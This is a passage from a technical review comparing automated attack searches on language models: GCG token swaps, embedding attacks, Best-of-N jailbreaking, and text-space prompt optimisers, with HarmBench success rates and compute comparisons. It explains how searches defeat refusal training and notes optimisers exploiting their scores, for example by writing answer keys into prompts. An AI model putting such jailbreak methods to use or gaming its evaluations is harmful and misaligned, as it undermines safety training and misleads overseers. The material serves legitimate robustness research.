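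At each step of these searches, the experiment tested 64 swaps drawn from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked best, and 64 swaps using tokens to which the model assigned high probability in that position. The recorded sequence of prompts stayed fixed, so both groups of swaps started from the same prompts.

The swaps that raised the activation came almost evenly from all 1,024 ranks of the gradient's shortlist, so a token near the top was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom. However, the top ranks contributed a disproportionate share of the total gain, because a few of their swaps raised the activation by unusually large amounts.

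That exception matters because GCG adopts only the best candidate in each batch. If five swaps each raise the activation by 1 and a sixth raises it by 8, GCG keeps the sixth. The search therefore benefits from ranks that occasionally produce a large improvement, even if they don't produce more improvements than other ranks.

The even spread was also observed only within the shortlist, which was the top 0.4% of Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens. A gradient could separate these tokens from the rest of the vocabulary and still fail to rank them correctly against each other. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, the better-ranked ones accounted for more of the improvements.

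Among the swaps that the model considered likely, the improving ones clustered at both ends of the gradient's ranking and were spread evenly in between. Those at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, and Cardoso and colleagues take this as a sign that the gradient systematically undervalues such tokens. But the number of improving swaps at each rank also depends on how many of the sampled tokens had that rank. If the model often suggests punctuation and the gradient ranks it low, many improving swaps will have low ranks even if punctuation helps no more often than other tokens.

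These results agree fairly well with Wang and colleagues' finding that the gradient ranked swaps only slightly better than chance. Both experiments measure how accurate the estimate is at a single step. They don't show how much a better estimate would help a whole search, or how much a worse one would hurt it.

### Searches with a rough gradient or none

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* predicts the gradient by applying a linear formula to the model's hidden state at one intermediate layer. The researchers first fitted the formula to exact gradients from searches on 80 other prompts. They then ran 25 steps of GCG with the predicted gradient, and 25 with the exact one, on 320 requests from HarmBench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse. An automatic judge decided whether the model had complied. As a baseline, the researchers added one random string to each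 request without any search.

On Qwen2.5 3B, the attack succeeded on 50.9% of requests with the predicted gradient, 49.4% with the exact one and 5.9% with the blind random string. On Llama 2 7B, the corresponding rates were 19.4%, 17.2% and 8.1%. On Qwen3 4B, both versions of GCG had similarly low success rates, 4.4% and 5.0%. The margins of error are as large as 5.6 points, so none of the differences between the predicted and exact gradients is meaningful.

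A rough gradient is evidently enough for GCG's shortlist. Every search aimed for the same opening words, so the formula may simply have learned which tokens generally make those words more likely. A fixed list of such tokens might have worked almost as well as a gradient computed for each prompt.

The blind string does not isolate the effect of the gradient, because it also removes the loss measurements. To find out what the gradient adds, a researcher would have to draw GCG's candidates at random and still adopt the one with the lowest loss. Wang and colleagues' search with random swaps comes close to this. Its success rate of 37.5% on Llama 2 7B suggests that a search can achieve a good deal by measuring losses alone.

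Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, allowed their random baseline more attempts. They fine-tuned models of many sizes to classify text, for example to decide whether an email is spam, and then added ten tokens to each text to change the model's answer. Their RandomToken attack draws ten new tokens at random and checks the answer, repeating until it succeeds or reaches 1,280 attempts. On three of the six tasks, GCG ran for ten steps with 128 candidates each, so it also tested 1,280 candidates. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, as they assume, the gradients add only about 2% to GCG's compute.

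In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested both attacks on three film-review classifiers, each with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked examples with the correct labels, and R2D2 is a form of it that uses attacks made of real tokens. The table shows the percentage of reviews on which each attack succeeded.

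| Classifier | RandomToken, no defence | GCG, no defence | RandomToken, after R2D2 | GCG, after R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 97 | 8 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98 | 99 | 7 | 35 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 73 | 97 | 5 | 19 |

On two of the undefended classifiers, random strings worked almost as well as GCG, so these cases hardly test the gradient. If all reviews are equally easy to attack, a success rate of 93% with 1,280 draws per review requires only about one random string in 480 to work. A success rate of 8% requires about one in 15,000, and in that case GCG did far better than random strings.

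However, RandomToken differs from GCG in two ways. It uses no gradient, and it discards each string before drawing the next, so it never builds on a partial success. GCG's lead on the trained classifiers comes from both differences together. RandomToken did better in one case: against Qwen2.5 3B with He and colleagues' own defence, random strings succeeded on 38% of reviews and GCG on 26%. He and colleagues suspect that the random strings exploited the model's tendency to call negative reviews positive, which GCG had not fully exposed.

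When useful swaps are rare, even a weak gradient signal can greatly reduce the number of measurements the search needs. Suppose one swap in 1,000 improves the prompt, but one in 100 does among those shortlisted by gradient. Most shortlisted swaps still fail, but a batch of 512 has a 99% chance of containing an improvement, compared with 40% for a batch drawn from the whole vocabulary. On average, the search finds an improvement after 100 measurements instead of 1,000.

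The gradient helps much less when useful swaps are common. If 5% of all swaps and 6% of shortlisted ones bring an improvement, the shortlist only reduces the average number of measurements needed to find one from 20 to about 17. Wang and colleagues found that a step with gradients took 85% longer than one without, so on their hardware it would have to make 1.85 times as much progress to match the same time spent on steps without gradients. The advantage of a gradient-based method should therefore vary with the task, which may be why gradient rankings of swaps look so poor while GCG still beats random strings on hard targets.

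### Tasks with a known answer

None of these experiments shows whether a solution existed when the search failed. Carlini and colleagues' bracket-style test of 2023 used only cases that brute force had already solved. The better search still failed in about eight of every nine, and neither the model's robustness nor the restriction to real tokens can explain those failures. These should have been the easy cases, because brute force finds only solutions that are short or fairly common.

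GCG's large gain over AutoPrompt supports the same conclusion. GCG differs only in comparing token swaps at all positions in each step, rather than at one, so most of AutoPrompt's failures to force an exact string came from searching one position at a time.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train chat models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one of the smaller models, "LOVE" scored about 4.6, near the top.

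Such a ranking would be ideal for checking a gradient. A researcher could start from any token, compute the gradient, and see whether the shortlist includes the tokens with the highest true scores. Christian and colleagues were instead studying the values that reward models encode, and they used GCG only for longer replies, where a complete search is impractical.

The optimiser does have a weakness with short replies. With two to five tokens, the original GCG tended to return to strings it had already visited, so the experiments required a modified version. A likely reason is that GCG adopts the best candidate even if it is worse than the current string. With shortlists of 256 tokens per position, a two-token string has only 512 possible swaps, so mostly the same candidates come up at every step, and the search can move back and forth between two strings.

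The modified version found three-token replies that scored 9.4, about twice as much as the best single tokens. For longer replies to a similar question, it found a string of repeated letters that scored 9.7 and an ordinary English sentence that scored 9.3. These two replies share almost no words, which suggests that many different strings score nearly as well as each other, though nobody knows how far these scores are from the best possible.

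Cardoso and colleagues could also partly check GCG's results, because a search through a large dataset had already found texts that strongly activate each feature. If GCG's best input activates a feature less than one of these texts does, a better input exists. GCG came closer to the activations of the dataset's best texts for features in the model's early layers than for those in later ones. The comparison is not quite fair, since the dataset's texts could be longer than the ten or so tokens that GCG controlled.

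They also ran a cleaner test that doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance. They started GCG three times from the same prompt, with the same model and feature, so only the random choice of candidates differed. If one run reaches 90% of the dataset's highest activation and another stops at 70%, the second has missed a better input that the first found. The median gap between the best and worst runs was 20% of the dataset's highest activation. This test used features from the last layers and favoured hard ones, so the typical gap may be smaller.

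Starting the search from text that the model had generated worked better than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Cardoso and colleagues then tested whether the search gets stuck because the text becomes nonsensical. They added a penalty for text to which the model assigns low probability, and tried four different weights. Heavier penalties made the results worse across the whole set of features, so keeping the text fluent does not seem to help the search escape local minima.

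### The same models with continuous inputs

A search can avoid the constraint of discrete tokens by changing embeddings directly. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* includes such attacks on the same three models. The strongest takes ten small steps along the gradient and keeps the total change within a fixed bound. The table shows success rates in percent on HarmBench for this attack and for GCG, each with the exact and the predicted gradient.

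| Model | Embeddings, exact | Embeddings, predicted | Tokens, exact | Tokens, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 35.6 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 72.1 | 18.7 | 49.4 | 50.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.3 | 15.4 | 17.2 | 19.4 |

The attack on embeddings, which uses exact gradients, succeeded more often than GCG on all three models and was also faster. On Qwen2.5 3B, it processed about 0.6 prompts per second, compared with 0.2 for GCG. This was despite a test that should have been harder, because it left out requests that the model answered without any attack.

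Still, this comparison does not isolate the effect of using discrete tokens. The embedding attack could adjust every position in the prompt and use vectors that correspond to no text, while GCG could change only the tokens added at the end. The embedding attack's higher success rate may therefore mean that continuous inputs are easier to search, or that more successful inputs were available to it.

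The columns for the predicted gradient are more informative. Replacing the exact gradient with a predicted one hardly affected GCG, but it eliminated most of the embedding attack's successes. A method that moves along the gradient needs an accurate one, whereas GCG benefits little from accuracy because it uses the gradient only to choose a shortlist of candidate tokens. The researchers fitted a separate formula for each kind of attack, so the two predicted gradients may not have been equally accurate, but the difference in effect is very large.

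The exact gradient is much more useful when the search takes many steps. On Qwen2.5 3B, one step along it succeeded on 24.5% of requests, while ten smaller steps succeeded on 72.1%. So even with continuous inputs, the gradient is a good guide only near the point where it was computed, and the search does well because it can take a small step and then recompute the gradient. With the predicted gradient, extra steps helped much less or not at all, probably because its errors accumulate.

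For a single step, accuracy seems to matter less. In a separate test on Qwen2.5 3B, the predicted gradient had an average cosine of 0.39 with the exact one. Perfect agreement would give a cosine of 1, while two random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The predicted gradient succeeded on 12.6% of requests. A formula fitted to a different set of requests had a lower cosine, 0.33, but succeeded on 20.7%. The exact gradient succeeded on 6.1%, though the researchers had tuned the settings for predicted gradients, which may have put the exact one at a disadvantage.

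Carlini and colleagues' image attacks suggest the same conclusion, since they forced the chosen output every time, while text searches usually failed. This comparison is less controlled, because the two tests had different targets and an image has far more numbers to adjust.

Adversarial training provides another way to measure how much harder it is to search over discrete tokens than over continuous values. On Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues estimate that one training step with R2D2, which searches over tokens, takes 22 times as much computation as one with latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's hidden states by following gradients. GCG succeeded on 58% of reviews after R2D2 and on 2% after latent adversarial training. In this experiment, the continuous search was more effective at finding useful attacks during training and took less computation, though He and colleagues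 note that R2D2 might improve with more rounds of training.

### Model size and robustness

Larger models might be harder to attack by search because fewer adversarial prompts work on them, or because their gradients guide the search less well. Howe and colleagues covered the widest range of sizes, with Pythia models from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. They could compare such different models because they used classifiers, and even the smallest Pythia could do most of the classification tasks. They counted only texts that a model had classified correctly before the attack.

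Model size did not have a consistent effect. On film reviews, GCG succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and in a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones were somewhat more robust on two of four tasks.

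RandomToken, which uses no gradient, produced a similarly uneven pattern on Pythia. This suggests that misleading gradients do not fully explain the cases where large models resist GCG.

The trend was clearer in chat models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Each larger Qwen2.5 chat model resisted GCG better than the one before it. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, because larger models in their other experiments needed fewer examples to become robust. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG's success rate fell from 62.6% on a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 4.0% on one with 20 billion. The models came from different developers, so size is only one of many differences between them.

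A low success rate may also just mean that the search stopped too early. Howe and colleagues found that success rose smoothly as they gave the attack more computation. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the amount of computation, their results roughly follow

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a \log_{10}\kappa + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. The fraction on the left is the odds of success. With $a = 0.5$, for instance, ten times as much computation multiplies the odds by about 3.2, which would raise a success rate of 10% to 26%.

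Many of the searches that failed on a small budget would therefore have succeeded with a larger one. The formula can't show that all of them would have, because it is built to approach 100%, even if the actual success rate levels off below that at budgets larger than the researchers tested.

Adversarial training changes the model while the tokens and the search method stay the same. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, five rounds of this training lowered GCG's success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. The models also became more resistant to BEAST, an attack that builds a string token by token and compares losses without using gradients. At least part of the improvement was therefore real robustness, and not just gradients becoming less useful for finding strings that still worked.

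It was also quite narrow. The models had trained on attacks at the end of the text, and models of every size remained vulnerable when GCG placed its tokens at the beginning.

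## Search that proposes and scores whole texts

GCG measures the true loss of every candidate it tests, and much of its success comes from those measurements. A searcher can also drop the gradient and rely on measurement alone. Text-space methods do this in a loop of four steps:

1. Propose new prompts, usually based on the best ones so far.
2. Run the model with each prompt on a set of examples and score the responses.
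3. Select the prompts to keep.
4. Update whatever guides the next proposals, such as the list of kept prompts and the errors they caused.

*APEX* (2026), one of many programs that improve ordinary prompts this way, uses a very simple score. Let $s(P, x)$ be 1 if the model fully solves example $x$ with prompt $P$, and 0 otherwise. Over $n$ examples, the prompt's score is

$$\hat S(P) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(P, x_i).$$

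Reversing the score turns the same loop into a search for prompts that make a model fail. Ordinary prompt optimisation is therefore a harmless way to study how such searches behave.

### Three rounds on a classification task

Suppose a city council wants a model to label messages as "complaint", "question" or "request". The council has 50 labelled messages for finding errors and 50 others, the validation set, for scoring. In each round, a language model reads the best instruction so far and some of the errors it caused, then writes two new versions. The search keeps the two highest-scoring instructions so far.

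| Round | Instruction | Correct out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "Classify this message." | 31 |
| 1 | Lists the three labels and asks for one word | 36 |
| 1 | Asks the model to read the message carefully | 30 |
| 2 | Adds that a report of a fault is a complaint, even if phrased as a question | 41 |
| 2 | Adds that polite messages are requests | 33 |
| 3 | Adds a rule for messages with two purposes | 42 |
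| 3 | Shortens the better version from round 2 | 40 |

At first, the model makes up labels such as "grievance", so listing the allowed labels helps. In round 2, the editor notices that the model labelled "Why has nobody emptied my bin?" as a question. In round 3, the model labels only one more message correctly, a gain of 2 percentage points. The standard error of a score of 42 out of 50 is about 5 percentage points, so the last edit may have improved nothing. The council needs a third set of messages to measure how good the winning prompt is. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar loop, also with three rounds and a separate final test.

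### Ways to propose a prompt

Random proposals take the least computation. In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) drew random tokens from the vocabulary and put them between a text and its label, where a person might write "Answer:". They scored 160 such strings on 64 labelled examples and tested the best one on new texts. With GPT-2 Large, the average accuracy over nine classification tasks was 50.5% with "Answer:", 62.3% with the best random string and 62.0% with a string that a language model had helped to optimise. Across eight models, a random string had on average a better than 40% chance of beating the human-written one. At that rate, ten draws would almost certainly include an improvement. But most of these models were small and old, and the string only had to make the right label more likely. Random tokens could hardly replace a prompt that has to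 explain a specific rule, such as the council's rule about complaints.

Random edits can also build on earlier edits that worked. Maus, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, looked for a few tokens that would make an image generator draw dogs when the rest of the prompt described a mountain, without using words related to dogs. One of their methods represents the tokens as embeddings, randomly changes about a tenth of the numbers in them, and converts each embedding to the nearest permitted token. A classifier scores how much the pictures look like dogs, and the method keeps the change if the score improves. The embeddings can come from a different model, so the searcher needs only the generator's output.

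Beam search takes its proposals from a language model's next-token predictions. It builds strings one token at a time, extending each of the best strings so far with several likely tokens, scoring the results and keeping the best. With ten strings and ten extensions of each, building a 20-token string means scoring about 2,000 candidates. BEAST, the gradient-free attack that Howe and colleagues used on classifiers, uses beam search. Beam search tends to produce more natural text than swapping tokens, but it discards any beginning that scores well only after later tokens are added.

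Evolutionary search makes new prompts from those kept in earlier rounds, and current versions use a language model as the editor. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, an early relative of these methods. At each step, the editor receives three examples of the task and the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, in ascending order, and writes eight new instructions. On school mathematics problems, the search started from "Let's solve the problem", which gave 60.5% accuracy. It reached 71.3% at step 4 with "Let's break it down!" and 78.2% at step 6 with "Let's do the math!" Over the next hundred steps, it gained only 2 more points. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) cites evidence that OPRO depends heavily on the editing model and that smaller models make poor use of a long history.

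*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the editor more information. It runs a prompt on a small batch of tasks, then shows the editor the model's reasoning, the score and any written feedback, such as a compiler error message. The editor identifies what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same batch, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

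Newer systems leave more decisions to the editor. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAPO, in which a single agent decides which errors to inspect, which prompt to change and when to undo an edit. In *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent edits prompts first, then changes the sequence of steps in which the system uses its models if the errors point to a different cause. In the six comparisons where it changed the sequence, FAPO came out ahead by an average of 33.8 points, so wording is sometimes the wrong thing to optimise.

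A proposer can also learn from the scores through reinforcement learning, which adjusts its weights so that successful proposals become more likely. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, had a model write 16 system prompts, instructions that apply to every question, at each training step. A frozen copy of the model answered questions with each prompt, and the share of correct answers was the reward $r(P)$. If $\pi(P)$ is the probability that the proposer writes prompt $P$ and $\bar r$ is the average reward, training moves the proposer's weights in the direction

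$$\mathrm{E}\big[(r(P) - \bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi(P)\big].$$

If the average reward is 0.60, the proposer becomes more likely to write a prompt that earns 0.70 and less likely to write one that earns 0.45. This gradient is taken with respect to the proposer's weights, which can change by small amounts. The method needs no gradient from the model that answers the questions.

### Why real text avoids the gradient problem

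These methods score only text that the model could receive, whereas a continuous relaxation computes the loss on mixtures of tokens.

A rewrite can also change several words at once, which helps when two token swaps lower the loss only if they are made together. An editor might make both swaps in one new sentence because it draws on knowledge of how words combine.

These methods need only a model's outputs, so they also work on commercial models that return only text. Wang, Wang and Shang (2025) argue in *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations* that searches without gradients typically need more computation and may be less precise. Their experiments offer little evidence for this, because they mainly compare their own method with other gradient-based ones.

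### Scores that give little direction

A yes-or-no score on a single task doesn't show which of two failures came closer. If one proposal in 10,000 succeeds, a batch of 160 has a 98% chance of all failing, which leaves the search no way to rank them. Averaging over many examples helps, because a prompt can then improve from 31 correct answers to 36. Access to the model's probabilities also helps, because the token-forcing loss can fall long before the target text appears.

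Written feedback can indicate how to change a prompt, which a score alone does not. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA, on an 8-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning that trained the model itself on numerical rewards. GEPA raised the average result on six benchmarks by 9.6 points using about 3,900 runs of the system per benchmark, while reinforcement learning raised it by 3.7 points using 24,000 runs.

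Dumitrescu and colleagues tested the value of this information by hiding it from the editor. On questions that require facts from several documents, ReAPO reached 68.5% with GPT-4.1 Mini as the editor. When the editor saw only the total score, it found nothing better than the starting prompt and stayed at 39.3%. The details made little difference with GPT-5 as the editor, which reached 68.2% with them and 66.8% without. On a company's meeting-scheduling task, though, GPT-5 reached 71.1% with the details and only 36.1% without, below the starting prompt's 51.4%. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 already knew the public benchmarks from its training. If so, a capable editor can partly replace feedback with prior knowledge, but only on familiar tasks.

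### Scores that a search exploits

Noise inflates the best score in a search, just as it inflates the spread between prompts' scores. If four prompts all have a true accuracy of 70% and a researcher scores each on its own 16 examples, the highest of the four scores will be about 12 points too high on average.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much the final score overstated accuracy on new examples when a model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions. The gap was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection examples and 1 to 5 points with 256. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of proposals improved on the current prompt. In GEPA, the validation score overstated the gain by as much as 26 points with 16 examples.

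Such errors can account for an entire apparent gain. One search in *SPLICE* (2026) raised the validation score from 54.0 to 59.9, but the test score only from 56.2 to 56.3. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), the best of 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments improved the score by 0.019, less than the 0.027 that the best of 36 equally good prompts would gain by chance. Often, part of the gain remains on new examples. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 on new ones.

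More examples reduce the noise in the score, but a search can also exploit what the score rewards. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) warns that the editor can write a memorised answer key into the prompt. Testing on different topics removes the advantage of such a prompt, but the search can still produce one.

Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score so that it searched for an instruction that lowers accuracy on competition mathematics, without contradicting the task or leaving out anything needed to solve it. The winning instruction added irrelevant trivia, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. But most of the model's responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. The search had found a way to disrupt the answer format, so the lower score doesn't show that the model reasoned any worse.

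### Loss of variety

If a search always edits its best prompt, the proposals soon resemble each other. To avoid this, GEPA also keeps prompts that are best on particular tasks. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1 and 2, B solves only task 3, and C solves only task 1. GEPA drops C, because A solves task 1 as well as task 2, but it keeps B for task 3. It then picks A for the next edit with probability two thirds and B with probability one third, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is best.

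On four benchmarks, this rule improved the average result by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best prompt and 5.1 for beam search over a pool of four. ReAPO follows a single line of edits and still matches GEPA on most public benchmarks, so a pool may matter less when the editor can examine errors freely. The risk of following a single line showed up in a task about insurance claims, where an early edit told the agent to answer in plain text instead of using a submission tool, and every later version kept the mistake. ReAPO's final score was 80.2%, compared with 90.3% for GEPA.

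*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) points out that repeated sampling is also limited when a model produces only a few distinct solutions to a problem, because further attempts mostly repeat earlier failures. Raising the temperature adds variety, but changing the text the model continues from may work better. In two small models, *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that perturbing this prefix generally solved more problems in 8 to 32 attempts than raising the temperature did.

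### The cost of queries

Scoring takes many runs because every proposal needs its own set of answers. In its search on the mathematics problems, OPRO scored each instruction on about 260 questions. At eight instructions per step, its default 200 steps could require almost 420,000 answers, though the first six steps needed only about 12,500. GEPA saves runs by rejecting weak proposals after a small batch, but still uses most of its runs for validation.

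ReAPO with $R$ rounds of edits takes at most $(R+1)$ runs per training example, so five rounds on 100 examples take at most 600 runs. Dumitrescu and colleagues calculate that optimising prompts for six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $17.40 with ReAPO and $64.50 with GEPA. The 141 optimisation runs and accompanying tests in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) cost around $800. None of the methods improved GPT-5.6's average score on the chess puzzles, so spending more on a search doesn't guarantee a better prompt.

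### How prompt sensitivity helps the search

Searching over wordings can only work if wording affects the results, as it did in Yang and colleagues' tests of OPRO. "Let's think step by step." gave an accuracy of 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together." gave 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which combines the two, gave only 49.4%. Such differences make the effect of an edit hard to predict, but they also mean that trying more variations can turn up a much better prompt.

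Gao and colleagues worked out when such differences are large enough to guide a search. Prompts' scores vary partly because some prompts are better and partly because the model's answers are random. For example, with 30 questions, one answer to each and a success rate of 50%, randomness alone gives each score a standard deviation of 9.1 points. If the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, about 90% of the variance in scores comes from randomness.

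This matches their experiments. Reinforcement learning improved prompts for following precise instructions, where the choice of prompt matters a lot, but made no progress on 30 competition mathematics problems. Adding problems reduced the noise, but it also made the prompts' average scores more alike, because different prompts did best on different problems. Training worked when it used only the two problems that best separated good prompts from bad ones, and the resulting prompts also helped on other mathematics tests.

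The crudest way to use prompt sensitivity is to make small random changes to a prompt, run the model each time and stop at the first success. This search learns nothing from its failures. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 1\%$, the chance is 63% after 100 attempts. With $p = 0.01\%$, it is only 1%.

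*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) applied this idea to models trained to refuse harmful requests and found that the average success rate rose predictably with the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, describe the same pattern in mathematics problems that a model attempts many times. In both cases, the average success rate $A_k$ after $k$ attempts roughly follows a power law,

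$$-\log A_k \approx a k^{-b},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the model and the type of task. For instance, if 10% of tasks succeed on the first attempt and $b = 0.3$, about 56% succeed within 100 attempts and 86% within 10,000.

The power law is surprising because the chance that a single task remains unsolved falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain the difference by the mix of tasks. Suppose half the tasks have a success rate of 10% per attempt and the other half 0.01%. After 100 attempts, nearly all the easy tasks are solved but only 1% of the hard ones, for an average of about 50%. Further progress depends on the hard tasks, and the average reaches 82% only after 10,000 attempts. A suitable range of difficulties, with enough very hard tasks, produces a power law overall. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the law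 is only approximate because the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows.

A success found this way may be due as much to the model's randomness as to the new wording. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reran its successful prompts, and most of the new attempts failed.

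## Comparisons of search methods on the same task and budget

Each search method in the last two sections has been reported to work well, but usually on its own task, with its own budget and its own rule for success. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) looked at ten papers on automated attacks and found nine different test set-ups, with little overlap in the methods. They also found that the length at which testers cut off the model's response could alone change a success rate by up to 30%. Many older scoring rules search a response for fixed phrases, such as those that signal a refusal, and a response cut off early may not have reached one.

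Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length of model responses at 512 tokens, trained one classifier to judge most of them, and set aside 410 of 510 requests for final testing so that nobody would tune a method on them. They ran 18 methods against 33 models and found that each method did badly on at least one model, though no model resisted all the methods. Their benchmark made results comparable in most respects, but it did not set a common limit on computation.

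A fair comparison of search methods needs to fix, or at least report, seven things:

- the goal, since a method that is good at forcing an exact text may be poor at changing what a response means
- the access, since a method that reads gradients can't run on a service that returns only text
- the computation, including the work of any helper model that proposes or judges prompts
- the number of queries to the target model, which matters most when a provider charges for each one or blocks heavy users
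- the prompt length, since more free tokens allow more solutions
- the tuning effort, since researchers tend to know the best settings for their own method and use the defaults for its rivals
- the judge, since a lenient one raises success rates, and not equally for every method

### Queries and arithmetic

Two methods can rarely have equal computation and equal numbers of queries at once, and the choice between the two measures can reverse a ranking. For a model with $N$ parameters that processes $n$ tokens, a common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations is

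$$\text{forward pass} \approx 2Nn, \qquad \text{backward pass} \approx 4Nn.$$

Suppose two methods find a prompt that works on a model with 7 billion parameters. A token-swapping search needs 20,000 queries of 50 tokens each. At 2 operations per parameter per token, that takes 20,000 × 50 × 2 × 7 billion = $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations. A text-space method needs only 200 queries, but for each one, an editing model with 70 billion parameters processes 2,000 tokens of instructions and earlier attempts, and the target model processes 600 tokens. Each query therefore takes about $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations, for a total of $5.8 \times 10^{16}$. The text-space method needs about four times as much computation even though it makes a hundredth as many queries.

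The methods that researchers compare differ even more. In Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, GCG could evaluate up to 256,000 candidates for each request. PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request, could try at most 60, but each one required running a large helper model. Whether to count queries or computing time depends on who is searching. An outsider pays for queries and risks being noticed, while a developer testing its own model mainly pays for computing time.

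Counting arithmetic operations also leaves out work done before the attack. Boreiko and colleagues point out that an attack using a table of ready-made prompts would appear to need no computation. The same problem affects methods that start from a template or a string that worked before.

### Forcing ten random tokens

*Claudini* (Panfilov et al., 2026) compared 33 methods published between 2019 and 2026 on a task unrelated to safety. Each method must make a model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The search controls 15 tokens, which are the model's only input, and may use $10^{17}$ operations. Because the target is random, a method can't exploit what the model already tends to write. The researchers also removed the parts of each method meant to overcome refusals, such as templates and judges, so every method only tried to lower the token-forcing loss.

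For a model with 7 billion parameters, the budget allows about 285,000 forward passes over the 25 tokens, or roughly 550 steps of GCG with 512 candidates each. A good solution exists, because 15 tokens are enough for the target and a short instruction to repeat it. One AI agent in the study noticed within eight attempts that the search could start from a prompt containing the target, which gave a loss of 0.04. Panfilov and colleagues excluded this trick because it doesn't improve the search. But it confirms that nearly perfect prompts exist for these targets, so the other methods' higher losses reflect failures of the search, not limits of the model.

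The strongest earlier method, a variant of GCG called I-GCG with LSGM, had a loss of 4.02 on new targets for Qwen2.5 7B. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so part of the gradient bypasses the layer's own computation, and LSGM gives that part more weight. Automatic tuning of the method's settings lowered the loss to 2.45. The best method devised by Claude Opus 4.6, working as a research agent, reached 0.26.

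These figures appear to be averages per target token, although the paper's formula sums the losses. Uniform guessing from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.8 per token, or 118 for all ten, while even the worst method averaged less than 18. If the figures are per-token averages, the typical probability of each target token rose from 1.8% to 8.6% with tuning and to 77% with Claude's method. The standard deviation of that method's loss across targets was 0.4, larger than the mean, so it probably solved most targets almost perfectly and did much worse on a few.

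The table shows the losses on four other models, and the average over all five including Qwen. Lower is better.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| Projected gradient descent | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| Adaptive dense-to-sparse | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| I-GCG with LSGM | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
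| GCG, tuned | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG with LSGM, tuned | 3.35 | 4.38 | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.97 |
| Claude's best method | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

With default settings, GCG and the two continuous relaxations in the table performed about equally on average, but their results differed a lot on individual models. The dense-to-sparse relaxation of Hu and colleagues did worse than GCG on Qwen and Llama 2, but on Gemma 2 2B it did better than every other method, including all of Claude's. This counts against any general claim that relaxations are better or worse than token swaps. The older relaxations GBDA and PEZ did much worse, averaging about 11, which agrees with Zou and colleagues' finding that neither could make a model output even one exact target string.

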